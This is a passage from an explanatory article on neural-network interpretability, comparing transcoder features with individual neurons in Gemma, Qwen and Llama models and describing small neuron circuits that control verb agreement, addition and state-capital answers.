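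Features that reappear when a transcoder is retrained from a different random start often match a neuron. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. This result depends on the training method, though. A different type of transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 that reappeared but only about 13,000 that matched a neuron, so most of those that reappeared did not match one.

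None of this requires a neuron to have one recognisable pattern, because a copy can respond to the same mixture of patterns as the neuron. Google's published transcoder for Gemma 3 4B has a feature that matches neuron 5039 and, like the neuron, responds to both "red" and "transparent". Copies tend to be more selective than their neurons. The typical copy in this layer is active about a third as often as its neuron, even if the neuron is counted as active only when it is among the top 32. Part of learned features' advantage in interpretability tests may therefore come from a higher cut-off rather than better directions.

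### Two-word phrases

The advantage of learned features is clearest for specific phrases. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health", Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers for the single unit that best distinguishes texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of the two words. They then checked whether the pair appears in the text that most activates the chosen unit.

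| Model | Units | Top example contains the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Google's transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Standard transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder with a modified training objective | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

The six layers of Gemma 3 4B contain over 61,000 neurons, more than enough to give each of the 1,500 pairs its own, but none of the chosen neurons had its pair at the top of its list. Eight neurons together could identify a pair almost perfectly, with an average score of at least 0.98 in every layer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A person reading the neurons' trigger examples would not discover that they carry this information.

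This also explains why neurons that do well at recognising a property of a text may not detect that property specifically. Like the "social security" neurons, they may respond more strongly to something unrelated.

The 75.6% figure comes from the best of three transcoders, and the standard one for Qwen was barely better than neurons. Whether learned features detect phrases evidently depends on how they are trained.

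Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer divides most of its neurons into 128 groups, called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. A layer has about 90,000 of these routed neurons, nearly nine times as many neurons as a layer of Gemma 3 4B. Having more neurons may allow some to specialize in particular phrases. The router may also help by keeping neurons inactive on most unrelated text. The neurons in the expert that is always active matched only 0.9% of the pairs, but that expert is also much smaller, so the low rate could be due to its size or the lack of routing.

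### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

In a January 2026 paper, Arora and colleagues studied neurons by their causal effect on a model's output. They looked for the smallest set of neurons, or circuit, that lets Llama-3.1-8B choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by multiplying the change in each neuron's activation between the singular and plural versions of a sentence by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the answer. They used 300 sentence pairs for the ranking and tested the circuits on 40 others.

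The test replaces the activation of every neuron outside the circuit with its average over a set of sentences. Let *m* be the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is

(*m* with only the circuit intact − *m* with all neurons averaged) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with all neurons averaged)

If the three values of *m* are 3.6, 0 and 4, faithfulness is 90%. A second measure, completeness, tests whether the preference for the correct form disappears when the neurons *inside* the circuit are set to their average values.

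About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both measures. Those 200 are less than one in 2,000 of the model's 458,752 neurons, and the true share is smaller because a neuron used at two word positions is counted twice. Circuits built from autoencoder features were similar in size. Circuits built from the coordinates of the layers' outputs, which no non-linearity acts on individually, needed about 100 times as many units. This supports the argument that hidden units are special directions for the computation, although output coordinates are not the same control as rotated keys.

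The method makes circuits look somewhat smaller than they are. Averaging removes only what varies between sentences and preserves what a neuron contributes to all of them, such as information that a verb comes next. The attention layers also run as usual. The 100 neurons therefore carry the difference between singular and plural in sentences of a few fixed types, not the whole ability to produce a verb.

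Other tasks give similar evidence without averaging. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that setting 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B to zero lowers the model's accuracy on addition from 94% to 24%. Earlier researchers had picked out those neurons because the neurons' values point in directions the model uses for sums.

Changing the activation of a single neuron can change a model's answer. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron in layer 23 has the description *the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals*. Multiplying its activation by a factor between 0 and 2 could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. Earlier researchers who swapped single neurons in GPT-2 XL changed no answers, but they had not first ranked neurons by their effect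 on the answer.

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues also hand-picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from the 257 that affected the answer, and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group produced capitals of other states. These results show that good descriptions can predict a causal role, but not how often they do, since the other 234 neurons also affected the answer.

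These results are compatible with a rater finding no clear pattern in 36 of 50 neurons. The ranking selects a few hundred neurons out of hundreds of thousands, while the rater saw a random sample. A neuron in a circuit also needs to behave consistently only on the sentences in the task. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and cooking could be useful in a test of verbs, because cooking never comes up in the test sentences. The rater would see both kinds of text in the neuron's top ten and might find no pattern.

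Descriptions can also miss a role that a neuron clearly has. Arora and colleagues ran 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose estimated effect on the answer varies with the sum's last digit. One in layer 21 almost perfectly picks out sums that end in 1, but its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. Another, in layer 28, matters for sums that end in 7. Its description mentions years in texts about American presidents and gives 2017 and 1797 as examples, but leaves out that both end in 7.
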